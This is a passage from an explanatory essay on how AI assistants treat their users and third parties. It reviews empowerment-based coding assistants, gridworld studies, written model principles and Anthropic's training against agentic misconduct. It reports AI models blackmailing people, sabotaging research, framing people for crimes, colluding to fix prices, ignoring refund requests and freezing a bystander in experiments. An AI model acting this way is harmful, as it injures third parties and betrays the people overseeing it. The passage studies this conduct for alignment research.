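An assistant can also help by stopping. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained coding assistants to complete the predictable parts of a program and leave the choices to the programmer. Their method builds on empowerment, a measure of how much influence a person's actions have on what happens next. Someone locked in a room has less empowerment than someone with the key, whatever either wants to do.

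The researchers measure the mutual information between the programmer's next piece of text and the future of the program, which is how much knowing the first tells you about the second. If the next piece of text is easy to guess, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well type it.

To create training examples, the software cuts an existing program at a random point. A language model estimates the probability of the text that actually came next, and the software selects the longest continuation that satisfies

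−log₂ P(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold. At η = 0.32, the continuation must have a probability above about 80%. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, each given what came before. The first three together have a probability of 81% and all four have 24%, so the assistant learns to suggest three and stop.

The training data came from 4,138 competition problems, with solutions written by the language model Gemma 3, which also simulated the programmer in the main tests. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer solved more than twice as many problems as with the strongest alternative.

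Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, or pieces of text. Fourteen preferred the trained one (p = 0.015 in a one-sided test). It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they had accepted.

These results support making fewer and shorter suggestions more clearly than they support the theory behind doing so. The untrained assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, and a simpler method of shortening them might have pleased people as much. For this study, the researchers also set η to 4, which allows continuations with an estimated probability as low as one in sixteen, far too low to limit the assistant to obvious completions.

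The method doesn't interrupt people with questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that other agents could also act automatically when a person's next action is predictable. This makes sense for closing a bracket, but a predictable action can still be important. Someone who approves nearly every payment may want the agent to ask each time, because the check is there for the rare payment they would refuse.

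### People outside the conversation

All these methods improve an agent's behaviour towards the person it is working with, or at least its success with them. None of the rewards contains a term for a third party. If an assistant moves somebody else's appointment to please its user, CollabLLM's reward goes up when the user is satisfied, regardless of whether the other person has to rearrange their day.

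In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in small gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then measured whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander had less, in 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

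| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant that inferred the user's goal often froze the bystander, possibly because the bystander's movements got in the way of helping the user. The empowerment version assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's prospects, so it had less reason to prevent that movement. It protected the bystander only by accident, because neither version gave the bystander's interests any weight.

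Comparing the trained assistant with a random one makes some cases ambiguous. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped behind a box. A random assistant may eventually move the box, so a trained assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander, although it has done nothing to them. Whether this is harm or only a failure to help depends on the baseline, as it did with the courtesy term for cars.

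Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment, which amounts to a caring coefficient of 1 for each. They tested it in 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Someone still has to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up for the bystander.

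### What the written principles say

Written principles can cover third parties even when a numerical reward leaves them out. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 distinguishes the people and organisations whose instructions Claude acts on, including users and operators, from everyone else, and tells Claude to care about the wellbeing of both groups. When Claude negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. Under the constitution, Claude should also not harm or deceive third parties on behalf of those it works for.

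The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec address the matter more by limiting what an agent may do. An instruction in an email or on a web page has no authority by default, so a third party can't redirect an agent just by writing to it. Under the spec, agents should also stay within the scope that their users or developers have agreed to, limit side effects, and seek approval when necessary. These rules protect some third parties, but approval generally comes from the user or developer, who may not be the person affected.

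Neither document specifies how many minutes of a user's time a model should give up to spare a stranger inconvenience. Both leave that to the model's judgement, so their effect depends on what the model learns from them.

### Training against blackmail

The best published evidence on training with such principles comes from Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail found in the agentic misalignment study. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tool use. They tested several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

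| Additional training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more explanation of the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the improved material | about 1% |
| A much smaller set of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user, rather than the model, could reach a goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model helps them think it through. After training on these examples, the model behaved better when it faced a temptation itself, which suggests that it had learned more than how to recognise the test.

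The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to match the relevant part of the constitution more closely, and when the researchers skipped that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

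It is less clear whether the models came to give more weight to the people they might have harmed. The researchers produced the better-reasoned examples by temporarily giving the model extra instructions. The most effective set told it to be transparent, follow society's rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, but did not mention the interests of the person being blackmailed. The training may therefore have worked mainly by strengthening constraints, which for blackmail is arguably better than giving more weight to other people's interests.

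But a model that avoids blackmail can still be inconsiderate in ways that its training emphasised less. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has used these methods for every production Claude model since Opus 4.5. Later models still colluded to fix prices and ignored customers' refund requests in Andon Labs' simulations when instructed to maximise profit.

Before the additional training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in one sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model then behaved less like the character it had learned in safety training and more like the AIs in science fiction. Businesses often choose their own names for their assistants, so developers should also test whether a model stays considerate under a new name.
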